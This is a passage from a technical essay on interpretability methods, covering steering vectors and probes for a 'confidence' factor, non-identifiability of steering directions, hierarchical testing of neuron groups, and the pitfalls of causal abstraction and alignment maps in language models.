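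The test can't show whether the network uses the factor if the indicators are linear probes at the steered layer. A probe with weights w has the reading w·x on an activation x, so adding αv to x changes the reading by α(w·v), whatever the network does afterwards. Developers often choose v as the average activation on confident texts minus the average on hedged texts. Steering then changes each probe's reading by α times the difference between its average readings on the two sets of texts. If the texts fit the structural model, these changes will be proportional to the loadings even if no later layer responds to v.

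The developer therefore has to measure the indicators at later layers or in the model's behaviour. Measuring at later layers only partly solves the problem, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it. The vector v is still present at later layers, so a probe's reading there changes by α(w·v) even if the layers in between do nothing with v. The developer can subtract that amount, but behavioural measures avoid the problem. For C1, the developer could count hedging phrases. For C2, the developer could ask the model how likely it is to be right, and for C3, record how often it stands by an answer after an objection. The developer must then use the loadings of the behavioural measures.

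Even a careful test can fail for reasons unrelated to the factor. The vector may also affect something else, such as reply length, or one measure may already be near its maximum. Weak steering reduces the second problem. To address the first, the developer could compare vectors from different sources, such as debates, quiz answers and medical advice. If they all act through one factor, their effects should be multiples of a single pattern, which the second test checks. Varying the strength of one vector can't replace this comparison, because any vector's effects are roughly proportional to its strength when steering is weak.

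### Different vectors with similar effects

Suppose the confidence vector passes. It still may not be *the* direction that the network uses for confidence. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't single out one vector. For weak steering, the change in the model's output is approximately

αJv

where J is a matrix that holds the sensitivity of each output to each neuron in the steered layer. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ change the output equally. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

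The argument applies to only one prompt at a time, because J depends on the prompt. A vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another, and the proof doesn't show that any vector is inert on all prompts. A layer with a few thousand neurons feeds a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so there may be no exactly inert direction. It is more plausible that many directions have very small effects.

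Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits. They computed each steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added random perpendicular vectors of length 1, and scored the model's replies with automatic classifiers. The average difference was small, 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. However, a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that matters, so we would expect a small difference even if the network used a single confidence direction.

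They also compared the usual difference of averages with the first principal component of the same activations. The table gives the cosine between the two vectors and the difference between their effects, in standard deviations.

| Trait | Llama, cosine | Llama, difference | Qwen, cosine | Qwen, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
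| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

All but two of the differences are below 0.2, the level Venkatesh and Kurapath treat as negligible. The result for sentiment in Llama is the most striking, because the two vectors point in largely opposite directions. But two vectors with almost no effect would also give similar results, so the comparison is convincing only where each vector clearly outperforms no steering.

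Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about assistant behaviour, using vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. Yet the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because vectors from different large samples of one prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99.

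Several quite different vectors can therefore produce a similar change in behaviour. This doesn't refute the claim that the network uses confidence, since the vectors may share the component that causes the change, but it is another reason not to rely on the angle between a confidence vector and a politeness vector.

### Reading a factor and changing it

The best probe for confidence may not be the best vector for steering it. Suppose confident and hedged replies differ by 1 on average on the first of two neurons and not at all on the second, and that within each kind of reply both neurons have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8. The second neuron carries no information about confidence by itself, but it helps to cancel noise in the first. The best linear probe therefore has weights (1, −0.8). It ranks a random confident reply above a random hedged one 88% of the time, compared with 76%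 for the first neuron alone. But steering along (1, −0.8) also lowers the second neuron, whose average is the same in confident and hedged replies.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and λ is a setting rather than a factor loading. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe in the example, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. A stronger push has larger effects of every kind, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

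In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing, for both concepts in every model. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched.

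Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes and steering vectors between models, using a linear map fitted to neutral text. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. However, nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.

If steering along a probe's weights has little effect, the network may still use the factor. The developer should also try steering along the difference of averages before concluding that confidence has no causal role.

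### When steering backfires

The proportionality test uses average effects, which can hide a lot of variation. Braun and colleagues measured how far steering moved a model's preference between two answers. Steering moved it the wrong way for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They computed the preference directly from the model's outputs, so randomness in generating text can't explain the reversals.

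Steering worked best on datasets where the differences between matched pairs of training activations pointed in similar directions, and where the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. A developer would expect both properties if one fixed direction encodes the behaviour.

Braun (2025) attributes the failures to using a linear method on behaviours that the model often represents nonlinearly, in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of the study. That is plausible, but the same results could arise if a dataset mixed several linear factors under one label. The study also covers only one model, from 2023.

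Some of the variation in the effect of steering depends on the state of the model. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer factual questions 18–44 percentage points more often where they had given inconsistent wrong answers, but only 2–5 points more often where they had repeatedly given the same wrong answer. A developer who steers confidence should therefore report the share of replies that moved the wrong way and check whether the effect holds for different kinds of prompt.

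### Testing groups of units

Before intervening, a developer may want to know which neurons to intervene on. Testing thousands of neurons separately produces many false positives, and neurons that carry the same information can make one another hard to detect. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, a procedure that addresses both problems by testing groups of neurons before their individual members.

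The researcher first uses one sample to arrange the units of a layer in a tree, with strongly correlated units in the same branch. On a second sample, the researcher tests whether the whole layer carries information about a target, then its two main branches, and so on, stopping wherever a test finds nothing. For a group C, the hypothesis under test is

Y ⊥ S_C | S_rest

The null hypothesis for a group of units is that, once the values of the other units are known, the group's values give no further information about the target Y. In a layer of 32 units, the whole layer is tested at the 5% level, a group of eight at 1.25% and a single unit at about 0.16%. These levels keep the chance of any false positive in the tree of groups at or below 5%, provided that each test is valid.

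Conditional dependence is weaker evidence of use than an intervention, because a group can carry information about the target that no later layer uses. The paper demonstrates this in a simulation where 16 of 32 units carried information about the target, but the network used only eight of those. Tests on activations detected all 16. The procedure can instead test relevance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the output. These tests detected only the eight units that were both informative and used. In one variation, however, they also detected units that the network used but that were merely correlated with informative ones.

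The test can also miss a neuron that the network uses. If two neurons carry identical information and the network uses both, neither adds anything to the other, so the test will detect only the pair. A negative result for one neuron is therefore not evidence that the network ignores it.

In a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences in 12 cell types, the relevance-score procedure selected 112 of 352 units. Such a list would give the developer candidate units. To show that the network uses them for confidence, the developer would still have to change their values and observe the replies.

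### Matching a network to an algorithm

A more ambitious approach, causal abstraction, compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simple algorithm. For example, the developer's algorithm might compute a confidence value from the prompt and then choose wording to match. To test it, the developer takes the part of the activation thought to hold confidence and swaps it between two prompts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that change the wording as the algorithm predicts. Shafran and colleagues used swaps of this kind to score their mixtures of factor analysers.

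Researchers usually learn an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that each variable has its own coordinates, and swap those coordinates instead of a set of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any reversible function, it can match essentially any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. Their other assumptions are fairly mild, such as that different inputs have different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer. Since each activation then identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself and, after a swap, produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Passing the test can therefore reflect the map's computation rather than the network's.

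The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. In experiments, however, Sutter and colleagues often learned one. One task was to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, they passed 80% on small random networks. For one algorithm for the simpler task, though, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

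In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps the researcher allows. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. With this restriction, the claim that a network implements an algorithm can again turn out false. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after a Pythia model had finished training.

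Searching for a variable with a linear map assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, much as factor analysis assumes linearity. If a linear map fails, either the network doesn't use the variable or it encodes the variable nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation had been shown to play such a causal role. The weekday circle is not an exception, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it.

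Even linear maps can give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for both, since both are singular. A sentence about a man has the values (−3, −1), and one about a woman has (3, −1). If a researcher replaces the first sentence's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the second's, the first sentence's values become (0, 2), and the model writes "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, although the neuron that records gender has no effect on its output.

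The same paper found such false features in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses the factor. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that restricting the maps reduces the problem but does not remove it.

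A developer can guard against this error by fixing the direction before looking at the outputs. In the example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common for women and men, the average activation for women minus the average for men lies entirely along the extra neuron. Swapping along that direction leaves the verb unchanged, which is the correct result. A map trained to make the swaps succeed could select the diagonal instead.
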